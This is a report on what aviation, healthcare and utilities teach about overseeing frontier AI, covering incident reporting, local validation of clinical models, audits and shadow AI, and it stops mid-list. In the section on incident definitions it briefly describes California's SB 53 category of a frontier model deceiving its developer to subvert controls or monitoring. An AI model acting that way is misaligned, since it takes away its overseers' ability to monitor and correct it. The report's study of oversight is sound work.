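# Slow AI Adoption in Regulated Sectors: What Aviation, Healthcare and Utilities Can and Cannot Teach Frontier AI Oversight

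## What the question is and the terms it needs

Airlines, hospitals, and power and water utilities all answer to public safety regulators, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe these sectors as slow to adopt it. The usual explanation is that they have to show that equipment is safe before they use it. This requirement interests researchers who study the oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that companies build on them. An agent is a model that plans and carries out a series of actions through software, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. Rules for the makers of these systems are a few years old at most, while aviation, healthcare and utilities have decades of practice in testing equipment, reporting failures and investigating them. The question is how much of that practice would help in overseeing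 frontier AI.

The lessons a slow sector offers frontier AI oversight depend on why it is slow. Suppose two hospitals start using the same AI model for reading scans three years after most others. The first spent those years testing the model on its own patients' scans and sending back versions that failed. The second had no money for AI until the third year, then bought what its neighbours had bought and used it without testing it. A survey of AI adoption would record the same date for both. But a regulator of frontier AI could copy the first hospital's test protocol, and could learn from the second only what happens when nobody checks the model.

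### Three kinds of lag

Adoption lag is the delay between AI's spread in the fastest-adopting sectors and its use for comparable work in another sector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts coding assistants, which spread among software developers within one to four years of release, with diagnostic systems in healthcare. After matching human accuracy in research, those systems often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. But writing code and diagnosing patients are not comparable work, and a missed tumour does more harm than a program that fails to run, so the contrast does not show how much of the delay is due to the sector and how much to the job.

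It is also unclear who counts as the adopter. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "adoption" to mean an individual, team or firm's decision to use a technology. In a hospital or a power company, those decisions can come at quite different times, so it helps to separate three kinds of lag.

The simplest form of slow adoption is late first use, where organisations in a sector start using AI for any purpose later than organisations elsewhere. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* put adoption in EU transport at 8% in 2024, compared with 13% for the whole economy, and had no comparable figure for healthcare.

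Late use in safety-critical functions means that an organisation uses AI for office work but not for work in which a mistake could injure someone. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), the owner of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California, installed a generative AI tool there in late 2024 to search millions of pages of regulations and technical reports. The head of the company that makes the tool said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now". World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes the company's later assistant for the whole US fleet, which is also a tool for finding records. Aviation set a similar limit some years earlier. Will Hunt's study, summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, found automation in predictive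 maintenance, decision support and route planning, but not in full control of the flight.

When official approval comes late, staff may start using AI before their organisation does. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators. At all but one of the operators, interviewees described staff using public chatbots without permission. In several cases staff started before any policy existed and continued after an approved tool arrived. Some software vendors had also switched on AI features in products the operators already used, before anyone had assessed those features. The interviewees knew of no unsanctioned agents and no safety-critical use, but they were senior people describing what they could see, and the researchers concede that they may have missed some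 local practice. Healthcare has the same problem. Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Wolters Kluwer in which 17% of more than 500 healthcare workers admitted to using unauthorised AI.

A single power company could have engineers who have used a chatbot for years, an approved assistant introduced last spring, and no AI in the control room. A survey could classify it as an early adopter, a late adopter or a non-adopter, depending on which of these facts it covers.

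### Who builds AI, who uses it and who oversees them

A developer builds a model and a deployer puts it to use. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models on large amounts of text and other data, test them, and sell access through chatbots, agents and programming interfaces that other firms use to build products. Hospitals, airlines and utilities are deployers. The same model may draft a discharge note for a hospital and a price filing for a water company, and its developer cannot test it in advance for every such job. A company that runs its own agents on its own computers is both developer and deployer.

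The distinction affects legal reporting duties. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires both developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. For general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", only the developer has to report, to the EU's AI Office.

Each of the older sectors has its own overseers:

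- In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and airlines. In the EU the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs, and national authorities supervise most airlines.
- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices, including some software, may go on sale, while the Joint Commission, a private body, accredits hospitals. In the EU, organisations known as notified bodies check most higher-risk devices, and national authorities police the market.
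- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. EU countries have their own energy and nuclear regulators, with an EU agency, ACER, to coordinate the energy regulators.

Frontier AI developers have no overseer of similar age to those in aviation, healthcare and utilities. The closest equivalents are the EU's AI Office and a California law, SB 53, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

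### Testing before use and checking afterwards

Pre-use approval is a rule that someone must accept evidence that a system is safe before it may be used. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of airliner until the FAA or EASA has accepted the manufacturer's evidence and certified it. In some industries the evidence takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) describes a nuclear safety case as sorting a plant's components by their relevance to safety and analysing the design against the regulator's requirements. The UK's AI Safety Institute has discussed extending safety cases to frontier AI. *Towards an AI Observatory* found only a few narrow attempts to write safety cases for AI in the nuclear and neighbouring sectors, and the two it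 cites concern hypothetical systems.

Approval rests largely on tests that the maker ran. Local validation means testing a model on the deployer's own data and in its working conditions, before use and again at intervals. The standard cautionary example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by Epic, a supplier of hospital records software. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the model looked accurate in internal validation, then missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was in the historical records but would not be in the record of a patient whom nobody had yet diagnosed. A hospital would have had a fair chance of noticing this problem if it had run the model silently on current patients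 for a few weeks before anyone acted on its alerts.

A deployment audit is a documented examination of how an AI system performs, or how an organisation governs it, in the setting where people use it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public hospital system and gives its staff two general-purpose AI chat tools. Its inspector general examined them in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026). The department required testing before use for a dedicated AI "scribe" that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It required no such testing for the chat tools, which its leaders likened to search engines, although clinicians were using them to write similar notes. An auditor could find that mismatch only by looking at how staff used the tools, because the department's written rule for high-impact AI was sound.

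### Incidents, near misses and investigations

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a safety limit, such as a cockpit fire that burns a crew member. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as a wrong dose that a nurse catches before it reaches the patient. Near misses are far more common than serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which 82% of reported safety events hurt nobody.

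Fields define "incident" differently, which makes their records hard to compare. In aviation, a fire that burns someone is an "accident", while a fire that the crew puts out at once is an "incident", as *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and requires power companies to report many precursors of large-scale harm even when no harm was close, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025).

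AI laws mostly set the threshold for an incident closer to actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires a harm that has happened: a death or serious injury to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve actual harm. The fourth, which does not, covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. A frontier developer's other near misses can therefore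 fall outside all three laws.

Even a sensible definition achieves little if people don't report incidents or if their reports aren't passed on. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call that NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says "foreshadowed" the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. The United pilots had told their company, but a NASA presentation (2021) notes that there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the system would not work if the FAA itself received the reports.

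The remedy was protected reporting, which shields the reporter's identity or limits the penalties the reporter faces. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA. NASA's staff remove every identifying detail and destroy the original report. The FAA may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it imposes no fine and no licence suspension under four conditions:

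- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when they knew or should have known of it.

Independent investigation is an inquiry by a body that did not build, operate or approve the system. After a US airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out the cause, and the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA do not control the inquiry. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this separation is essential because without it operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to cooperate with the NTSB because it has no power to regulate.

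### Three views and five questions

According to the borrowing view, frontier AI needs the kinds of safety practice that health and transport already have, because many of its risks appear only after release. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) take this view of incident reporting. According to the late-importer view, regulated organisations mostly end up with vendors' models that they have not tested themselves, so their slowness has produced little worth copying. According to the poor-fit view, the practices may work well in their own sectors but depend on conditions that frontier AI lacks, such as a single industry with its own specialist investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) draws this contrast between aviation and AI.

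A person can hold parts of more than one. Wei and Heim favour incident reporting for AI and still doubt that ASRS is the right model for it, partly because rival developers may not want to share what they know. Five questions of fact divide the views:

1. Is the lag real, and is regulation the reason for it? Managers in the Australian interviews also blamed licence costs, five-year planning cycles and databases from the 1980s, and none of those is a safety test.
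2. What does approval test? The borrowing view is at its strongest if authorities examine how a model behaves in the job it will do, and weaker if general-purpose chatbots can reach the same job without approval.
3. What do audits of AI in use find? Regular local validation by hospitals, airlines and utilities would count heavily against the late-importer view.
4. Do incident reports reveal AI failures? A reporting form with no place to record that AI played a part can fill a large archive that is silent on the subject.
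5. Do these practices work on frontier developers? The frontier incidents of 2026 gave the new reporting rules an early trial, and the poor-fit view implies that rules modelled on aviation will miss much of what matters.

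## The case that slow, regulated sectors have practices worth borrowing

Researchers who want frontier AI oversight to borrow from older industries start from the observation that nobody finds every fault in a complex product before selling it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many harms from general-purpose AI appear only when people use it.
2. Testing before release cannot find all of them.
3. Older industries had the same problem, and learned to collect reports of failures and near misses and to act on them.
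4. Frontier AI developers and regulators can copy the design of those systems without going through the accidents that taught it.

Gailmard and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, give the fullest account of why testing falls short. Some risks are known unknowns. For example, a developer can foresee that hospitals will use its model but not know how the model will behave there. Others are unknown unknowns, such as an ability nobody expected the model to have. Other companies also fine-tune models after release, training them further on their own data, and this can weaken the developer's safety features. The developer cannot test those versions before release because they do not exist yet.

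Aviation's tests are far more mature than AI's, but they can't fully predict how an aircraft will perform in service. The FAA certifies an airliner component by component, using theoretical models, but according to a National Academies report, no model or test can fully represent the real world. Airliners became reliable partly because the industry learned from decades of failures that the models had not predicted. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts the death toll of civil aviation since powered flight began at about 185,000. The case for borrowing is that AI oversight could use what other sectors have learned without repeating such loss of life. Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, which compares the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, also argues for building on existing practices rather than starting from scratch.

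### Adverse event reporting

The Stanford group proposes adverse event reporting, in which a government body collects specified information about harmful events through mandatory and voluntary reports. Regulators know less about AI than developers do, and they have far less money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Gailmard and colleagues expect licensing, auditing and active monitoring to require upfront funding that governments may not provide. A reporting system could build on programmes that agencies already run.

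One proposal would require developers to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and let users and other companies report voluntarily. Starting with a long list would make the serious reports harder to find among trivial ones. The FDA's Sentinel programme, which monitors the safety of medical products, began with a narrow scope and widened it as its systems matured. Under the proposal, AI failures in medical devices would go to the FDA's existing MedWatch programme, and those in aviation would go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

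The group based its design on 21 studies of American reporting systems and then compared 11 such systems. Some of the evidence is strong within its own field. In the RADAR project, which began in 1998, university researchers investigated reports of drug reactions and found harmful effects of cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed. They found these effects faster than the FDA did alone.

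The Stanford researchers concede that incident reporting has two gaps when applied to AI. First, reports do not show how common a problem is without usage data, which the regulator would need from the developer. Fifty reports of a chatbot giving dangerous dosage advice could come from a thousand conversations about dosage or from a billion. Second, people can only report events they recognise. A pilot usually knows when another aircraft has passed too close, but a patient whose doctor relied on a subtly wrong AI summary may never find out.

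### Nine industries and seven design choices

Wei and Heim provide the most systematic guide to deciding who reports what to whom in an incident reporting system. From 22 candidate industries, they chose nine with public, well-documented reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They described these systems along seven dimensions, then checked whether 30 articles and reports on AI incident reporting covered the same seven. Only three covered them all, and 18 did not discuss whether reporting should be compulsory.

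Most choices in designing an incident-reporting system depend on its policy goal. The goal can be learning, so that an industry avoids repeating a failure, or accountability, so that somebody answers for it. Few systems achieve both, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. One option for AI is to build a voluntary system for learning, modeled on the FAA's, and a separate one for public complaints that a regulator can follow up with audits.

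Who reports harm, and to whom, depends on where the harm falls. Pesticides can poison the farm worker who sprays them or a consumer hundreds of miles away, so American pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments. Harm from general-purpose AI could be as scattered, and few victims will report it to a regulator. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a product problem reported it to the shop or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time.

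Reporting systems also differ in which incidents they accept. Wei and Heim distinguish safety incidents, which harm people, property or the environment, from rights incidents, such as discrimination, and security incidents, in which an outsider exploits a weakness in a system. Most of the reporting systems they reviewed do not accept both safety and rights incidents, but the EU AI Act puts both under one reporting duty. Security reports need more secrecy than safety reports because publishing a weakness can help attackers.

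The level of risk materialisation is how far a danger has progressed towards harm. A model that can produce convincing fake videos of politicians is a hazard, and it becomes a "situation" once the public can use it. If someone makes such a video and social media platforms remove it before it spreads, that is a near miss, and if it spreads and does damage, it is a harm event. The nuclear and civil aviation systems seem to accept reports at both early and later stages. AI may need a separate channel for the early stages, because outside experts who test models can find a hazard that no ordinary user would notice.

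Enforcement concerns whether reporting is compulsory or voluntary. Hospitals, for instance, must report severe incidents to state agencies, while near-miss reporting is mostly voluntary. As evidence on outcomes, Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The wording of these laws also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

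Reports can be open (every reader sees who filed them), confidential (only a few trusted people know) or anonymous (nobody else knows). ASRS removes names before sharing what it learns, while compulsory reports from companies are usually open or confidential. The drawback of anonymity is that investigators cannot go back to the reporter with questions.

The seventh dimension is what the recipient does with a report, which may be to share it with trusted parties, publish it, investigate, or penalise someone. The International Atomic Energy Agency shares reports among its members. It generally expects a country to have a national reporting system before joining the international one, so that national staff can filter out purely local problems. American cybersecurity data, by contrast, is hard to combine because 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

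Wei and Heim picked these industries because they had well-documented reporting, so the comparison is a better guide to which design choices fit together than to whether reporting makes an industry safer. They also did no full cost-benefit analysis. The one direct attempt they describe to copy a successful system into another industry went badly. The Federal Railroad Administration modelled a programme for close calls on ASRS and had the same trusted operator, NASA, run it. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. That count treats a large carrier and a short branch line alike, so it may understate how many workers the programme covered.

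### Industry bodies, investigators and auditors

The railroads' experience makes it important to know why companies cooperate with a voluntary scheme. In the Oxford paper *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) study industry bodies in aviation and nuclear power. They draw four lessons from each industry and turn them into two recommendations for national regulators and five for AI industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. They argue that voluntary schemes can use companies' own expertise to reduce risk without burdening them excessively. Their evidence on aviation and nuclear power includes regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories, but they have to argue by analogy that AI companies would behave the same way.

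The main body of this kind in nuclear power is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to police safety at their own plants. But Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are balking at joining.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose a system that relies less on goodwill. It would have three channels, because each has gaps on its own. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents, other people and groups could voluntarily report what the law does not cover, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. A single authority would set the minimum information for every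 report, and each agency would adapt the form to its field. When Dixon and Frase wrote, the two main public databases of AI incidents categorised harm differently, which made their records hard to compare.

Dixon and Frase find warnings as well as models in the older sectors. Healthcare relied on voluntary reporting, which left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government moved from voluntary standards towards compulsory reporting in selected fields. Dixon and Frase most want to copy the investigative boards in transport, which look for the root causes of accidents. They propose an independent agency to do the same for significant AI incidents.

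*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside experts access to confidential information, without waiting for an incident, so that they can check developers' safety and security claims. Much of the proposal follows safety engineering, which treats accidents as failures of a whole system. Auditors would examine a company's models, software and computing hardware, and how its managers make safety decisions, including decisions about models used only in-house. They would specify the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review.

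Auditors would also rate how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels they would rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say the top two are not yet feasible, so the methods that would give the most confidence still have to be invented. Several of the precedents they cite for sharing secrets safely, including financial audits and consumer product testing, come from outside aviation, healthcare and utilities.

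### Where the argument relies on analogy

These proposals draw conclusions about AI from evidence about drugs, aircraft, reactors and data breaches. Some of the researchers carefully acknowledge this gap. Wei and Heim, for example, value AI near misses on the condition that AI incidents follow proportions like those in healthcare or other industries, which nobody has shown.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* relies on historical comparison more openly than the others. It uses the tobacco and oil industries to argue for outside checks on what companies say about risk. Tobacco companies campaigned to cast doubt on the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them, and ExxonMobil called global warming forecasts speculative while its own researchers were making accurate ones. The report also cites pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as cases where regulation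 made people safer and left the industry healthy.

These examples show that companies sometimes hide what they know and that an industry can survive safety rules. They don't show how often either happens, because they were chosen to illustrate lessons. The report does not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies, and it notes that a state can enforce a building code within its borders far more easily than it can contain software. It also notes that drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

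### What the practices owe to slowness

The practices worth borrowing from slow, regulated sectors predate chatbots by decades, which suggests that they don't depend on slow AI adoption. In 1938, Congress required evidence that drugs were safe before they could be sold, after more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which had gone on sale with no safety testing. According to Gailmard and colleagues, drug companies' duty to report adverse reactions followed in 1962. Aviation's protected reporting dates from the 1970s, and INPO from the aftermath of Three Mile Island.

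Cybersecurity, one of the nine industries, supports the same conclusion, since software companies are not known for moving slowly. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected 5–10% of all computers on the internet within a day. The US defence research agency and Carnegie Mellon University then set up a centre to coordinate responses to such attacks.

Strict safety rules may slow AI adoption, or the rules and the slow adoption may both exist because mistakes in these sectors can kill people. Either way, the practices worth borrowing are those that hospitals, airlines and utilities already used for drugs, aircraft and reactors. These practices would be just as valuable if the sectors had adopted AI early.

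In each of these cases, political will followed a disaster, which is a problem for anyone hoping to copy the design without the accidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 1976 article that documented 339 computer crimes from 1974 and suggested ways to improve security, yet policymakers went on responding to incidents one at a time. AI regulators can easily copy a reporting form from aviation, but getting companies to fill it in honestly may be harder if their industry hasn't had an accident like Three Mile Island.

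A defender of the slow sectors can reply that slowness at least gives them time to prepare. A utility with no AI in its control room can still decide, before the first accident, how operators will report an AI error, which tests a vendor has to pass and who will investigate a failure. Aviation seems to be using the time. Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Forum 2026 Report* (2026) describes a two-day meeting in Brussels at which about 240 people from regulators, airlines, manufacturers and other organisations discussed the use of AI in operational safety. But a meeting is weak evidence of preparation, and changes to reporting forms and approval rules would be stronger evidence.

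The reply also applies only to jobs where AI is not yet used. It comes too late for the unapproved chatbots that staff at Australian infrastructure operators were already using. Frontier developers have an even shorter interval before use, because they can use a new model internally before anyone outside the company has seen it.

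## The case that late adopters take on AI they have not tested

On the late-importer view, organisations that adopt AI late rarely use the extra time to test it. A small hospital waits because it lacks money and specialists, and it still has no specialists when it buys a model. The model has been running elsewhere for years, so everyone assumes that somebody has checked it. Most of the evidence for this view comes from American hospitals, and the case for airlines and utilities relies far more on analogy.

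### How an untested model gets in

Small organisations often lack the staff to test AI tools. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, found several that reported a lack of technical infrastructure and of staff to validate AI tools. Even where specialists exist, this work may not be part of anyone's job. One radiologist interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* did it "voluntarily without getting paid". The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) describes how clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, worked out that a scheduling tool in their records system might harm patients because it used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. A hospital without such staff could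 have used the same tool and noticed only that more appointments were filled.

If nobody can compare products, the easiest seller to choose is the company that already runs the hospital's patient records. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic supplies the records system for 42.3% of US acute care hospitals, which hold 54.9% of the beds. Leaving Epic can cost a large health system from hundreds of millions of dollars to over $1 billion. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that, in a 2025 American Hospital Association survey, hospitals on Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely to use predictive or generative AI than similar hospitals with other records vendors. Buying from Epic may be sensible. Its defenders point to dependable installation and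 a single company to hold responsible, but neither makes a model accurate. Hospitals depend less on the records vendor for generative AI. Among hospitals using it, 85% had a tool from a third party and 61% had one from the vendor.

The buyer then has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the easiest evidence to get is that other hospitals have bought the product. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, think imitation is probably one reason generative AI spread so fast. But if each hospital treats its neighbour's purchase as proof, a hundred purchases may involve no more testing than the first. A hospital can also be wrong to rely on a regulator's clearance, because the maker's tests may not have included patients like its own.

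Even a hospital that tested the AI it bought may be running a different version a year later. The FDA lets makers of AI devices specify future modifications in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) therefore recommends that radiology departments watch for new software versions as well as new scanners. At some of the Australian infrastructure operators, vendors had switched on AI features in products already in use, so the operators had no purchase at which to ask for a test.

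Meanwhile, staff use general-purpose chatbots, as the Veterans Affairs clinicians did for their notes. An organisation can be properly assessing one product for approval while its staff depend on another.

### Why a model tested elsewhere can fail locally

A model can perform exactly as well as it did in the vendor's tests and still be much less useful at a new hospital. Four terms explain how:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition for whom the model raises an alarm.
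- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises none.
- Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right.

Suppose two hospitals each run the same model, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on 1,000 patients. The condition it detects affects 10% of the patients at Hospital A and 2% at Hospital B.

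| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| All alarms | 170 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

As a formula:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

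Nurses at Hospital B answer about six false alarms for every real one. If they start to ignore the alarms, the model's 80% sensitivity no longer helps patients much.

Real tools can do worse than this. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collects outside tests of Epic's predictive tools. One of these tools, the Deterioration Index, predicts which inpatients will need intensive care or die. At one alarm threshold, a study at Yale New Haven's hospitals found a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 91%, and only 6% of alarms were correct. At a higher threshold, 14% were correct, but sensitivity fell to 24%. Which threshold is better depends partly on how many staff a ward has to answer alarms, which the vendor does not know.

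The worked example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but they can also change. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes institutional shift, which comes from moving a model to a new hospital with different patients, equipment and procedures, from operational shift, which comes from changes over time within one hospital. Some models also use inputs that describe how a hospital works rather than how ill the patient is. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) questions how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

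### One vendor's error at many sites

If 200 hospitals buy the same model instead of each building their own, a badly chosen input affects all of them rather than one, and a faulty update can reach them at about the same time. The fault may also be hard to spot, because each hospital sees only a few odd cases and can attribute them to its own data or staff. The pattern appears only when someone compares sites. Hellmeier and colleagues note, for example, that alerts per patient from Epic's sepsis model rose substantially across a sample of 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived.

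The review by Patel and colleagues makes that kind of comparison, using 22 published studies. Its main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who has the condition than to one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, the company's own results averaged 0.89 and the outside results averaged 0.76. Differences in the patients studied may explain some of that gap, since two of the three outside studies covered only people with cancer. But the third, of 215,731 older adults, found 0.82, still below Epic's average.

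The Deterioration Index shows why an average can't replace a local test. It averaged 0.79 in outside evaluations, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80, but results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. A hospital at the bottom of that range could not have predicted its own result from Epic's figure.

### Replacing one-off validation with recurring local validation

External validation means testing a model on data from a population it was not trained on. Researchers often do it once, on whatever datasets they can get, and buyers treat a pass as proof that the model works in general. Youssef and colleagues propose replacing it with recurring local validation (*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, 2023). Each hospital would first test the model on past records of patients whose outcomes it already knows. It would then run the model in silent mode, recording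 the outputs without showing them to clinicians, and compare them with what happened to the patients. The model could be fine-tuned on the data from that period, and the hospital would repeat the tests for as long as it used the model.

If a hospital has no suitable data, Youssef and colleagues would run a pilot rather than rely on a test at a similar hospital. They argue that nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines.

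Hellmeier and colleagues propose that a hospital repeat the tests on a fixed schedule, after events such as a safety problem or a change in procedures, and whenever continuous monitoring detects a shift in the data. The hospital could do this testing alone, but retraining the model takes technical access that only the manufacturer has, and it may need regulatory review. A small hospital that got a poor result could stop using the model, change the alarm threshold if the product allowed it, or ask the vendor for help.

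Awais and Rehman suggest minimum checks for departments without data scientists. Before using a model, staff would assemble a representative set of local scans and compare the model's output with radiologists' readings or another accepted standard. Once the model was in use, they would track the number of alerts, the cases in which radiologists overrode it, and any changes to scanners or protocols. The starting team would be a lead radiologist, someone from IT, a medical physicist, a quality and safety lead, and a contact at the vendor. That team is modest for a city hospital, but a rural hospital may not employ a medical physicist.

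A shortage of cases is harder to overcome than a small team. At Hospital B, only 20 of 1,000 patients have the condition. If the model caught 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 58% to 92%, so the hospital could not tell a good model from a mediocre one. A utility that loses only a few transformers a year would have the same trouble testing a model that predicts transformer failures. Testing a model that forecasts electricity demand would be much easier, because the utility could compare its forecasts with actual demand every hour. Chatbots are hard to test for a different reason. A discharge summary, for example, has no single correct version, so someone has to check it against the patient's record.

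Software can reduce the cost. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes ModelAuditor, an AI agent that simulates changes in the data and reports how a clinical model performs under them. An audit costs less than $0.50 and takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop. But the simulated changes are guesses about how a hospital's data will differ, so the audit is a cheap first check that doesn't replace testing in silent mode.

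Hospitals can also share the infrastructure. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports on open-source software installed at six Canadian institutions. The software was used to move one heart-imaging model from silent mode to monitored use. At one centre, the platform's models for reading images of the heart's arteries completed 515 of 607 jobs, and the failures came from scans that lacked the necessary views. The six institutions include major heart institutes and university hospitals, so it is unclear how a small hospital would manage.

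Someone still has to pay for staff time. Vendors could include local testing in the price, though they have an interest in a good result. A utility could ask its regulator to let it recover the cost through customers' bills. For rural American hospitals, the most likely source is the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program, which Richwine and colleagues see as a possible way to build AI capacity. States are already using some of the money to expand AI, but it is unclear how well they will track the results (Zionts and Tahir, 2026, *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*). A state could make local validation a condition of each grant, so that the grant also pays for testing.

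### Open models and agents that other companies run

Incident reporting also suffers when late adopters take on AI they have not tested, because New York's RAISE Act puts the duty to report on large frontier developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a Cornell University memo published in October 2026 in response to the law, objects that the law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, while the danger from an agent depends more on what its user lets it do. The memo proposes judging risk by how autonomously a system acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use.

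Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a second gap. The developer can't see what happens on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want reports from every company in the deployment chain. Suppose a utility buys a maintenance agent from a small software firm that built it on a downloaded model, and the agent closes the wrong valve. The model's developer would not know, and the law would not require the firm or the utility to report it.

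The memo makes three further points:

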